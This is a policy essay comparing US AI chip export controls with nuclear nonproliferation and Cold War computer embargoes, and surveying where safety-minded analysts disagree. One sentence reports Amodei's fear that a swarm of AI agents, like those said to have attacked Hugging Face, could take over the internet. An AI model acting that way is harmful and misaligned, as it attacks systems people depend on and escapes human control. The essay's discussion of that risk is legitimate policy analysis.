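In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The main nuclear exporters began meeting the next year to agree on common export limits, and in 1978 France backed out of building a reprocessing plant for Pakistan. But according to Nuclear Weapon Archive, Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had committed the country to the bomb at a secret meeting in January 1972, so the limits came too late to influence that decision.

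Pakistan turned to centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter, explosive kind of uranium from the heavier kind. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who had worked for a contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco, brought home stolen plans. Supplier controls made smuggling necessary, so Pakistan bought the parts abroad through a network of middlemen. Kroenig dates Pakistan's first assembled weapon to 1990. From 1987 to 2002 Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

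Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that the spread of these centrifuges slowed the countries that bought them, although it looks like a clear case of denial making the world more dangerous. Pakistan dropped work on a simpler machine to use Khan's plans, which were incomplete and for a design Urenco had already abandoned. Montgomery cites an estimate from *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) that Pakistan's centrifuge took six years to develop, compared with an average of two for countries that designed a simple one themselves. Libya and Iran got the same difficult machine, often as used or broken parts.

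Khan's network also exposed its customers. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya, and in 2003 they intercepted a ship whose cargo they had tracked from the factory. Libya then gave up its nuclear weapons programme. Iran's centrifuges were based on a design from the network, and knowledge of that design later helped saboteurs damage them. North Korea had more success with Khan's technology, but its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium it had made without his help.

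The comparison of six years with two is weaker evidence than it seems, because the countries that designed their own centrifuges included Sweden and Italy, which had stronger industries than Pakistan. Pakistan might have needed more than two years even for a simple machine, and Libya might never have built one. Montgomery's stronger argument is that smuggling leaves a trail, which investigators can sometimes use to shut a programme down.

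### Missiles and a rocket engine

In 1987 the United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement to restrict exports of missiles and their parts. It had some early success. Argentina had been developing a ballistic missile, the Condor II, with Egypt and Iraq, and gave it up in the early 1990s under American pressure. The lack of parts was one reason, but Argentina had also recently returned to democracy and wanted better relations with Washington.

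India was harder to stop. In 1991 it arranged to buy Soviet rocket engines that burned liquid hydrogen, and the technology to make them. The United States said the sale broke the missile rules, and it imposed sanctions on both sides. In 1993 Russia agreed to deliver finished engines but keep the technology. India's first engine of its own design failed in flight in 2010, and a second flew successfully in January 2014. Being denied the technology probably set India's space programme back by a decade or more.

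Washington's restrictions delayed India's liquid-hydrogen rocket technology but did much less to slow its missiles. Liquid hydrogen boils away, which makes it a poor fuel for a weapon that has to stand ready for months. India's military used solid fuel instead, and in April 2012 it tested a missile that could reach Beijing.

Controls on parts may also become less effective as a programme matures. Hyuk Kim, a specialist quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, says that governments then want fewer physical items and more know-how. Know-how is harder to stop at a border than engine parts are, because an engineer can carry it in memory.

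### How nuclear technology became easier to make

Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who once advised the US State Department, thinks that controls on enrichment technology are no longer useful. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes his comparison of two plants. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed about 12,000 people at its peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. The centrifuge plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

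Kemp studied the history of 21 programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries to find out how countries had obtained centrifuges, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries had obtained them with minimal staff and equipment. Kemp also drew on studies that the American and British governments had kept secret. In one early report, an American contractor warned that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant, though it would need foreign help to do so quickly. The National Security Archive has published the report in *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*.

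Kemp concludes that technology stopped being a serious barrier during the 1970s and 1980s, because the basic centrifuge had stayed the same while ordinary factories had become good enough to make it. Libya, and possibly Iraq, were exceptions because they could not manage a research programme well enough, and controls can make such problems worse. But most countries that mastered the centrifuge never built a bomb. Kemp thinks they stopped because they had good relations with the United States and faced no serious threat, so he would put more effort into changing what governments want.

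### Does foreign help spread the bomb?

If Kemp is right that technology is no longer the obstacle, help from abroad should make little difference. Kroenig found that it made a large one. He examined every country in each year from 1945 to 2000 and recorded whether it had ever received "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with weapon design, a significant amount of bomb material, or help in building a plant to produce it. Twelve countries had received such help by his count. He then used a hazard model, which estimates how much a factor changes the chance that a country gets the bomb in a given year, while allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other factors. The result was

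hazard with help ÷ hazard without help = exp(2.093) ≈ 8

so a country that had received help was about eight times as likely to acquire the bomb in a given year as a similar country that had not. When Kroenig compared only countries that were already trying to build one, the ratio fell to a little over four.

These figures depend on very few cases. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in those years, and only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive help. The study's margin of error means the true ratio could be anywhere from about two to 28. The result held when Kroenig removed each of the three countries in turn, and it grew when he matched countries that got help with similar ones that did not. But matching can only account for differences that researchers can measure. Suppliers tend to help countries that share their enemies, as Kroenig found in other work, and such countries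 may want the bomb more than their neighbours do.

Industry mattered even more than outside help. Countries that made their own steel and had large power grids were about 31 times as likely to acquire the bomb as those that did not. Kroenig and Kemp therefore agree that a country with strong industry is much harder to stop. Denial would have made the most difference to countries that badly wanted a weapon but had little industry. China, the target of today's chip controls, is also highly motivated, but it has strong industry.

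Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving this peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish it, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of training scientists and supplying research reactors. Rising Powers Initiative, describing his later book, *Atomic Assistance*, lists American help to Iran before its 1979 revolution among his examples. Suppliers had hoped to strengthen friendly relations with the countries they helped, but such relations can end.

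The political scientist Nicholas Miller disputes how often this happens. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), he argues that a nuclear power programme increases a country's technical skill but also attracts foreign attention and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. The debate over selling chips to China is similar. Fuhrmann's findings suggest that sales help the buyer develop its own expertise, while Miller's argument suggests that they also give the seller leverage over the buyer.

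A seller's hold over a buyer depends on what it sells. A reactor that runs on imported fuel stops being useful when deliveries stop, whereas an enrichment plant lets its owner make fuel, and perhaps bombs, indefinitely. Nuclear exporters have therefore been much more willing to sell fuel than enrichment plants. For China, finished chips are more like the fuel, and chipmaking tools are more like the plant. The comparison supports stricter limits on tools than on chips, but it makes chip sales look safer than they are. Ordinary reactor fuel isn't enriched enough for a bomb, while the same chips can run a translation service or train a dangerous model.

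### The sanctions nobody had to impose

Economic sanctions have a poor record against countries that are already building a bomb. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this record leaves out most of their benefit. Suppose ten governments want nuclear weapons and the threat of sanctions deters eight. The two that go ahead are likely to be those that care least about trade, and they ignore the sanctions imposed on them. Someone who counted only the sanctions actually imposed would see two failures and no successes.

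Miller finds that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the American threat of sanctions credible by writing it into law, sanctions have rarely stopped a nuclear programme already under way but have discouraged other countries from starting one. Reviewers of Miller's later book in an ISSF roundtable found the argument convincing, though the evidence is necessarily indirect because nobody can observe a programme that a government decided not to begin.

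The chip controls did not work this way. China already had a large AI industry when Washington imposed them, and no decision by China would have prevented them. They could still discourage other countries, for example by showing a Gulf government what it might lose by passing chips to China. In separate recommendations for policymakers, Miller (2019) advises offering prompt and meaningful relief to a country that accepts a bargain, without waiting for it to change its behaviour on many other issues. The chip controls include no such offer.

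### What the treaty offered in return

The most successful effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons combined restrictions with benefits. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments began signing in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they get access to nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The five countries that had tested weapons by then, including China, could keep them but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

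Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is only part of the reason, since many countries had allies to protect them or no strong reason to want the bomb. It also failed to stop Iraq and Libya from running secret programmes as members, or North Korea from withdrawing in 2003 and then testing a bomb. A Belfer Center report on American nuclear policy describes the treaty as "already stressed", with China's arsenal growing and some American allies less sure of American protection.

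On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby proposed a similar bargain for AI, in which the United States and China would jointly offer AI to other countries on condition that nobody publishes the weights of dangerous models. He thinks Washington had to choose in 2022 between holding China back and recruiting it to keep powerful AI away from terrorists and rogue states, and that it may have chosen wrongly.

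His guest, Chris McGuire, who handled technology policy towards China in the Biden White House, said officials had considered joint management and rejected it. They thought it much riskier than a large American lead, and they did not expect China to cooperate in good faith. McGuire thinks Chinese officials see arms control as a tool the United States used to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War. He also noted that China did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992.

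China's late entry into the Non-Proliferation Treaty supports both of them. The treaty began without a major power and brought it in later. But China joined 28 years after its first nuclear test, as one of the five countries allowed to keep their weapons, and by then it had given Pakistan a bomb design. Beijing would probably want the same privileged position in any AI treaty, which would mean accepting it as an equal of the United States. Such a treaty might keep dangerous AI from smaller countries and criminals, but it would not by itself restrain the United States or China.

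Belfield's proposal would offer countries that lack advanced AI something closer to the original bargain. Besides making chip sales conditional on regulation, he would create an international agency to spread the benefits of AI and check that countries follow the safety rules. He expects this to take decades, as the nuclear system did. The present chip controls include no way of sharing AI's benefits with China.

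### Locks for a rival's bombs

Refusing to share technology can also keep safety features from a rival. In the early 1960s American engineers fitted some nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without a code, such as a thief or a rebellious officer, from arming the bomb. Locks on Soviet bombs benefited the United States too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. A Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech in December 1962, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt it. McGuire says the two countries cooperated quietly on the technology while opposing each other on almost everything else.

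The question came up again with Pakistan after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when American officials feared that extremists might get hold of one of its weapons. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its weapons with guards, fences, training and other measures. But officials decided that the law did not let them share the locks. The treaty forbids its nuclear members to help any other country acquire nuclear weapons, and it does not count Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state, although Pakistan has the bomb. Some experts thought that once a country had nuclear weapons, everyone was safer if those weapons had good locks.

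There were reasonable objections to sharing the locks. Explaining how a lock connects to a warhead can reveal how the warhead works. A government that trusts its locks may also send assembled weapons to the front in a crisis instead of keeping them in pieces. And countries that expect help with safety after building a bomb have slightly less reason not to build one. Pakistani officials also objected that American locks might contain a hidden switch that disabled their weapons. Chinese regulators had a similar suspicion about Nvidia's H20 chip.

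The parallel is only partial, because the chip controls don't stop American researchers from publishing safety methods. The controls could still reduce safety testing indirectly. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes compute, and a Chinese company short of chips may use the ones it has for training and serving customers. Some safety methods are also harder to separate from capability than a lock is from a bomb. Training that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product, so a developer may hesitate to share it with a competitor. Tests for whether a model can help make a biological weapon are easier to share with another government, provided they don't reveal how to make one.

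### How AI chips differ

AI chips have some of the features that once made nuclear technology easy to deny. Few companies can make them, and much of the necessary skill comes from practice and can't be written down. Judging by TSMC's planned American plants, an advanced chip factory costs about $25 billion, more than a thousand times Kemp's figure for a small centrifuge plant. Chip controls can also hold back a frontier developer even if a fair number of chips get through, because the developer needs tens of thousands of them and has to replace them every few years. With nuclear material, a single successful theft could be a disaster, since about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium may be enough for a bomb.

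Chips also keep improving, while a 1960s centrifuge is still good enough to enrich uranium for a bomb. If a Chinese factory takes five years to learn to make today's best chip, American companies will have better ones by then. Denial can therefore preserve a lead in AI for longer than it could in uranium enrichment, at least while chips improve as fast as China learns to make them.

That advantage disappears if the danger comes from reaching a fixed level of ability, such as being able to design a deadly virus. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today will take about 40 of the same chips in five years. Chip controls would then be like the centrifuge controls Kemp describes, meant to block something that almost anyone could make.

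Montgomery also asks whether the main effect of an export control is to convince its target that a technology is worth having. This was a minor worry for nuclear weapons, because their value had been obvious since Hiroshima. The value of AI chips was less obvious in October 2022, so Beijing could have learned more from the controls.

Finally, nuclear exporters could justify their controls with a treaty that most of the world had accepted, whereas Washington wrote the chip controls itself and persuaded a few allies to support them. AI chips are also commercial goods that companies buy by the million and that improve every year. In that respect they are more like the computers that Western governments kept from the Soviet bloc than the parts of a nuclear bomb.

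## What did Cold War limits on computer sales do?

The closest precedent for the chip controls is the Western effort to keep advanced computers out of the Soviet Union. The United States and its allies coordinated this effort from 1949 to 1994 through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Soviet computing fell far behind in those years. Historians have argued at length about how much of the lag CoCom caused, but few have asked whether the lag made nuclear war less likely.

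### How CoCom worked

CoCom was based on an informal agreement rather than a treaty. Its members, 17 by the end, included the United States, Japan and nearly all of NATO. Their officials met in secret in Paris and kept lists of weapons, nuclear goods, and civilian goods with military uses, such as computers. All members had to agree before an item was added. Each government enforced the lists under its own laws, and a member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask the others for an exception.

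*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) reports thousands of exceptions to export controls each year in the 1970s, when relations with Moscow improved. Under one exception, an American company sold machines for grinding precision ball bearings, which probably helped make Soviet missiles more accurate.

The United States usually wanted longer lists of restricted exports than its allies, which cared more about the trade. In 1976 a Pentagon panel argued for controlling design and manufacturing knowledge, because a buyer can do more with that than with a finished product. But civilian and military factories need much the same knowledge, so the American lists grew. In the 1980s the Pentagon still wanted to restrict personal computers sold in ordinary shops. Reasoning similar to the panel's now supports strict limits on chipmaking tools.

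The worst quarrel came in 1982, when the United States responded to martial law in Poland by banning European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said her country had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their companies to deliver the equipment anyway, and the United States dropped the ban within months.

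Companies also broke the rules. In the early 1980s, the Norwegian state-owned firm Kongsberg and a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused earlier requests but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar machines.

### From original designs to copies of IBM

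Soviet engineers were close to the leaders at first. In 1951 they finished the MESM, continental Europe's first electronic computer that stored its own program, two years after the first British one. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, attributes the later gap partly to Soviet priorities. Soviet officials saw computers mainly as calculating machines for scientists and engineers, while American companies found a huge market in business record-keeping. IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400-series computers between 1960 and 1963, while Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of the M-20 and its transistor-based successor combined in about 15 years. Goodman thinks the Soviet military could have had better machines sooner if it had pressed for them.

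In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs, so customers could move to a larger model without rewriting their software. The Soviet Union's attempt at such a family, the Ural-10 series, was hard to program, and factories probably made no more than 1,000. IBM had built over 35,000 System/360 machines by 1970.

Soviet planners therefore decided to copy IBM's computers. The project, run jointly with Eastern European countries, was called Ryad, Russian for "series". The official history dates the decision to December 1969, but Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior Soviet scientific official had leaked it about five years earlier. Copying a proven design reduced the risk of failure and gave the Soviet bloc a chance to use software on which IBM and its customers had spent billions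 of dollars.

CoCom could do little to stop the copying, because thousands of IBM customers around the world had the software and manuals. In *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980), the CIA judged that IBM's technical documents, some public and some confidential, had helped the Ryad program more than IBM hardware had. Producing the computers was harder, and the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* described a project in serious trouble and at least three years behind schedule.

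The Soviet Union also stole technology on a large scale. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working on this, and smugglers were bringing in whole computers through shell companies and third countries. But Soviet organisations often competed for the same machine. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer.

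### How far behind was the Soviet Union?

American officials made several estimates of the lag, which differ partly because they measured different things.

| Estimate | Technology | Date | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maurice Mountain, a Pentagon official | Electronics | 1978 | 2 to 5 years |
| Pentagon, using leaked KGB documents | Microelectronics | Mid-1970s | 10 to 12 years |
| Pentagon, using leaked KGB documents | Microelectronics | Mid-1980s | 4 to 6 years |
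| CIA | General-purpose computers | Mid-1970s | About 7 years |
| CIA forecast | General-purpose computers | Late 1980s | About 15 years |

The Pentagon attributed the narrowing lead in microelectronics to Soviet theft and purchases. It was arguing for tighter controls, so it had a reason to emphasise how much the Soviets had gained from theft. The CIA expected the gap in finished computers to widen over roughly the same period. Both could be right, because a country can learn to make better chips while lacking the disk drives, software and repair service that make a computer useful.

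### Was it the controls or the planned economy?

Most studies attribute the Soviet lag in computing more to the planned economy than to export controls. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, report that even research designed to measure the controls' effect found no substantial evidence that it was large. They also point out that the gap did not close between 1969, when the United States loosened its controls, and about ten years later, when it tightened them. This is a weak test of the controls' effect because the most sensitive technology stayed restricted throughout.

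The Soviet Union's use of the technology that got through is better evidence. Soviet planners judged a computer factory mainly by how many processors it made, so its managers had little reason to supply good disk drives or to repair machines. Goodman found that a repair that took hours or days in the United States could take a year in the Soviet Union. An agricultural institute in Uzbekistan ran its Ryad computer for three hours a day instead of the normal 15, partly because the machine overheated in a room without air conditioning. AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* describes a similar waste of 4,000 photocopiers that Xerox had sold to the Soviet Union. In 1975, years after the sale, a survey found that 85% of Soviet design offices were still copying drawings by hand.

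But the controls probably had some effect. AFSA notes that Soviet officials lobbied hard against them, which would have made little sense if the controls were harmless. Philip Hanson, an economist who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Galeev and Sastry say that CoCom broadly worked, although they describe its enforcement as poor.

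British and French computer makers struggled to compete with IBM even in their home markets, although their governments belonged to CoCom, so the Soviet Union would almost certainly have trailed without the controls. Western European companies could buy American computers and have IBM maintain them, while the Soviet Union had limited access to both and did not want to depend on a foreign supplier. CoCom may well have delayed the most powerful Soviet computers by a few years, but the Soviet economic system probably delayed them more.

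### Did the lag make nuclear war less likely?

A lag in computing could have reduced the danger by making Soviet missiles less accurate. Less accurate missiles are worse at destroying an enemy's missile silos, which makes a surprise first strike less attractive. But the Soviet Union compensated with large warheads, and slower computers did not much reduce the damage a war would do. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a partly declassified review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, put the Soviet arsenal in the late 1970s at over 7,000 strategic nuclear weapons.

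Denying technology can also increase the danger if it leaves a rival's nuclear forces vulnerable. A government that expects to lose its weapons in a surprise attack has more reason to use them early. The board found that only about 15% to 18% of Soviet missile submarines were normally on patrol or in transit, and Soviet spies had learned how well the US Navy could track them. The milling machines from Toshiba and Kongsberg alarmed NATO because they could help make Soviet submarines quieter, and so more dangerous in a war. But if Soviet missile submarines also became harder to find, Moscow would have had less reason to launch early.

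Soviet early warning was weak too. Before the early 1980s, radar could give about 13 minutes' notice of American land-based missiles and 5 to 15 minutes' notice of submarine-launched ones. New radars and satellites raised this to about 30 minutes for land-based missiles. But Soviet planners thought that the Pershing II missiles NATO began deploying in Europe in late 1983 could reach Moscow in about 8 minutes.

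The board did not blame these weaknesses on poor computers, and better computers would not have ruled out mistakes. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a false alarm. American computers had also produced false warnings. In 1979 a training scenario appeared on live warning screens as a real attack, and in 1980 a faulty chip caused more false alarms.

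There is stronger evidence that falling behind made Soviet leaders afraid. In the 1970s the KGB built a computer model that combined about 40,000 military, economic and political measures into a single score for Soviet power, with American power set at 100. KGB analysts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60, and preferred 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it dropped below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

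In 1981 the KGB also ordered its officers abroad to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, such as lights burning late in government offices. When NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons in November 1983, in an exercise called Able Archer, the Soviet Union put aircraft in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert.

In *A Cold War Conundrum*, Fischer (1997) links this fear partly to the widening technological gap. Soviet leaders were also reacting to President Reagan's arms build-up, American naval operations near their coasts and memories of Germany's surprise attack in 1941. In their 1984 estimates, American intelligence analysts dismissed the alarm as propaganda, a judgement the board later rejected. Documents published by the National Security Archive suggest that at least some Soviet leaders may have been exaggerating their fear to stop NATO's new missiles.

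CoCom probably added only a little to this danger, because it was only one cause of the lag, which was itself only one cause of the fear. The KGB's score measured far more than computing, and the board found no evidence that the score was tied to any military plan. The alarm subsided after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, although the Soviet Union had not caught up in computing. Soviet leaders' view of American intentions seems to have mattered more than the technological gap.

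### Arms control while the controls stood

The United States and the Soviet Union reached their main nuclear agreements while CoCom was in force, including the 1963 test ban, the 1972 missile limits, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 1991 cuts to long-range weapons. In the summer of 1987, the US Senate voted to punish Toshiba for its sales to the Soviet Union, and Reagan and Gorbachev signed the intermediate-range treaty that December.

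So denying a rival technology does not make arms control impossible. But the agreements aren't evidence that the controls helped, because both the agreements and the controls depended on US-Soviet relations. Détente brought the 1972 agreements and more exceptions to the CoCom lists. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 led Washington to tighten the controls and ended any hope that the Senate would approve the next missile treaty. Lind and Mastanduno report that State Department officials sometimes wanted to ease the controls to encourage Soviet agreement on arms, but companies complained that switching trade on and off made contracts unreliable.

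These treaties also limited weapons that both countries already had in large numbers. None limited computing, the technology in which the Soviet Union was behind. An agreement to limit frontier AI would require China to restrain the same technology that the United States is withholding from it, and China may find that harder to accept.

### The supercomputer India could not buy

The United States also withheld powerful computers from countries outside the Soviet bloc. In the 1980s India tried to buy a Cray X-MP, one of the fastest computers in the world. US officials feared that Indian scientists would use it to design nuclear weapons and missiles. The United States refused to sell the version India wanted and offered a weaker one for weather forecasting, with restrictions on its use.

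In 1988 the Indian government set up a research centre, C-DAC, to build a supercomputer within three years. C-DAC completed the PARAM 8000 in 1991. It could in theory perform about a billion calculations a second, but it was harder to program than a Cray, and Cray was already selling much faster machines.

India could not buy the finished computer, but it could still buy smaller processors from a British company, Inmos, and it linked many of them to build the PARAM. Today's controls are harder to evade this way because they cover the powerful chips themselves, though Huawei also links many weaker chips to make up for each one's lower speed.

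The US refusal to sell India a supercomputer probably did little to prevent an Indian bomb, because such a machine was useful for improving nuclear weapons but unnecessary for making a basic one. India had set off a nuclear explosion in 1974 without needing a supercomputer, and it tested weapons again in 1998.

### How China differs from the Soviet Union

CoCom's members had little to lose by restricting sales to the Soviet bloc, which accounted for at most a tenth of their trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals. No committee like CoCom now sets common rules for supplier countries. Washington announced chip controls before some of its partners did, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile foreign chipmaking machines.

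China is also much better than the Soviet Union was at using technology it buys or copies. It learned to make solar cells and lithium-ion batteries partly from abroad, and it now accounts for about 80% of the world's solar cell exports and 80% of lithium-ion battery production. Levin and colleagues thought in 2023 that China still shared some Soviet weaknesses, including poor links between universities and companies. The success of DeepSeek and Moonshot since then suggests that these weaknesses matter less in AI than they expected.

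Chinese companies sell to customers around the world, which gives them money and a reason to improve their products. They can also hire engineers from foreign chip companies, as Galeev and Sastry note, while Soviet organisations rarely could. The first Ryad computers went into production about eight years after IBM announced the System/360, whereas Chinese AI models trail by seven months on average. Chinese chipmakers, however, are years behind.

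AI chip controls could also matter more for catastrophic risk than CoCom did. The Soviet Union already had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the United States, and better computers would mainly have helped it aim and manage them. AI chips can be used to create the dangerous technology itself, so withholding them could prevent or delay a danger that does not yet exist. But if Chinese leaders came to see AI as decisive, a shortage of chips could frighten them more than a shortage of computers frightened Soviet leaders.

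## On which questions do safety-minded analysts divide?

People who agree that AI could cause a global catastrophe still disagree about the chip controls. Most of the disagreement comes from a few questions whose answers would change a person's verdict. The main ones are how soon superintelligence will arrive, whether China would sign an agreement, how much worse it would be if China led, whether China would have made its own chips without the controls, and which danger matters most.

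### Who supports the controls?

Among people who warn about AI, Dario Amodei is the best-known supporter of the controls. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes him calling the sale of H200s to China "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". His essays on slowing AI down take the same position. In September 2026 he urged Washington to keep powerful AI chips and chipmaking tools from China and to act against smuggling and remote access, Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports. In November, after Washington had restricted remote access, he still wanted to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

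Amodei also backed the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which are meant to restrain China. Mowshowitz supports them too, based on what he knows of them, although he considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". So a person can favour the controls without trusting the American companies that benefit from them.

Chris McGuire, who worked on the export controls in the Biden White House, thinks they were worth imposing no matter how AI developed. Haydn Belfield supports them as the basis for his plan to sell advanced chips only to countries with certified safety rules.

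The doubters also differ from one another. The forum user alesziegler, the critic in the online debate about a pause, asked in *alesziegler's quick takes* whether selling H200s to China was bad for humanity. Many people whose judgement alesziegler respected thought it was, but alesziegler wrote that their arguments "just don't make sense". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, has called the controls a central example of hawkishness towards China. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, writing with Matthew Rendall, oppose racing to superintelligence, but their argument doesn't require opposing the controls, since someone could want to slow AI development in China without speeding it up at home.

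| Who | Position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Tighten the controls | Democracies must lead, and a lead gives them time to be careful |
| Mowshowitz | Tighten the controls | The United States can restrain China and still take precautions |
| McGuire | Tighten the controls | They pay off in any case and hurt China more as models grow |
| Belfield | Keep them, with a way out | Access to chips gives countries a reason to accept safety rules |
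| Brookings | Loosen them | Strict controls make sense only if superintelligence is near |
| alesziegler | Offer China a deal first | Superintelligence would probably go badly whoever built it |
| Habryka | Doubtful | The case for beating China assumes that AI will be easy to control |
| Rendall and colleagues | Avoid provoking a race | A race could end with nobody in control |

### How soon will superintelligence arrive?

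Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, wrote with Tal Feldman in January 2026 that chip policy depends largely on whether AI is accelerating towards superintelligence or about to level off. They argued that if superintelligence is within reach, rivals would struggle to copy it quickly, so Washington should tighten controls on every part of the supply chain "to the limits of enforceability". Brookings agreed that the policy depends on timing, but thought progress had already slowed. It concluded that without superintelligence on the way, strict controls would mostly shut American companies out of the largest chip market and let Chinese companies replace them.

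By September Amodei was writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build newer AI systems. He feared that within six to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents more capable than the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and no better behaved, could take over the whole internet.

One part of the Brookings argument still holds for someone who cares only about catastrophic risk: the effect of the controls depends on when superintelligence arrives. If it arrives by 2028, the controls will delay Chinese developers when it matters most, because China will still be short of chips. If it arrives in 2040, China will probably have had years to build up its own supply. By then the controls might have little effect on its compute, but foreign governments would no longer be able to track its chips, and Chinese leaders might still remember the embargo.

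But a short timeline also strengthens one argument against the controls. If only two years remain, the two governments have little time to repair relations, and if the controls delay an agreement, it may come too late. Short timelines therefore strengthen the case for the controls most clearly for people who have already given up on an agreement.

McGuire tried to justify the controls without relying on any forecast. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, he said that in 2022 he considered it a strong possibility, but not a guarantee, that AI would keep improving as developers added compute. He and his colleagues thought the controls had a positive return "no matter what", because the United States would keep a decisive resource if compute turned out to matter and would presumably lose only some sales if it didn't. This reasoning leaves out the possibility that the controls damage trust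 and push China to make its own chips, which could do great harm even if compute mattered less than he expected.

McGuire also expects the controls to hurt China more over time, because each new generation of models needs more chips. His host, Sebastian Mallaby, supported the controls in 2022 but began to doubt them after DeepSeek's success. Mallaby thinks a lead of three to six months matters less than how quickly companies and armies put AI to use. McGuire replied that faster adoption could not make up for being 18 to 24 months behind. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, so the present lead is much closer to Mallaby's figure than to McGuire's.

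*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, frames the central question in terms of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. If the first country to build AI that can design its successors without human help would gain a decisive lead, even a short delay could determine which country gets there first. If the benefits would come gradually, a rival that was a few months late could still catch up. A decisive lead would raise the stakes on both sides of the argument about catastrophic risk. Controls could keep such power from a careless or hostile developer, but they would also give Beijing more to fear and might leave the power with a single American company or the US government.

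Some people have changed their minds on narrower questions. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* first argued that policies on making chips would have little effect on AI risk, depending on timelines. After a discussion with Erich Grunewald, its author added that export controls probably would matter.

### Is an agreement with China achievable?

Supporters of the controls tend to expect less from negotiations. Amodei's September plan had three steps. AI companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with their governments' help. The third step was to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible". The steps could happen in a different order, and Amodei later praised the incident channel between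 Washington and Beijing, but he considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. Belfield also expects China to join late. His proposal for an AI project run by the United States and its allies leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of five phases.

If export controls make an agreement less likely, that matters little to someone who already expects none. In the online debate with alesziegler, one participant supported the controls partly because they thought futures without an agreement were much more likely than futures with one. Alesziegler doubted that estimate.

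In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein want an agreement and see restrictions as the way to get one. They argue that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should offer one that binds both countries and be prepared to slow China's AI development if it refuses. Unlike Amodei, they would therefore have Washington give up hope of a permanent lead. They agree with alesziegler about what China would accept, but are more confident that threats would work.

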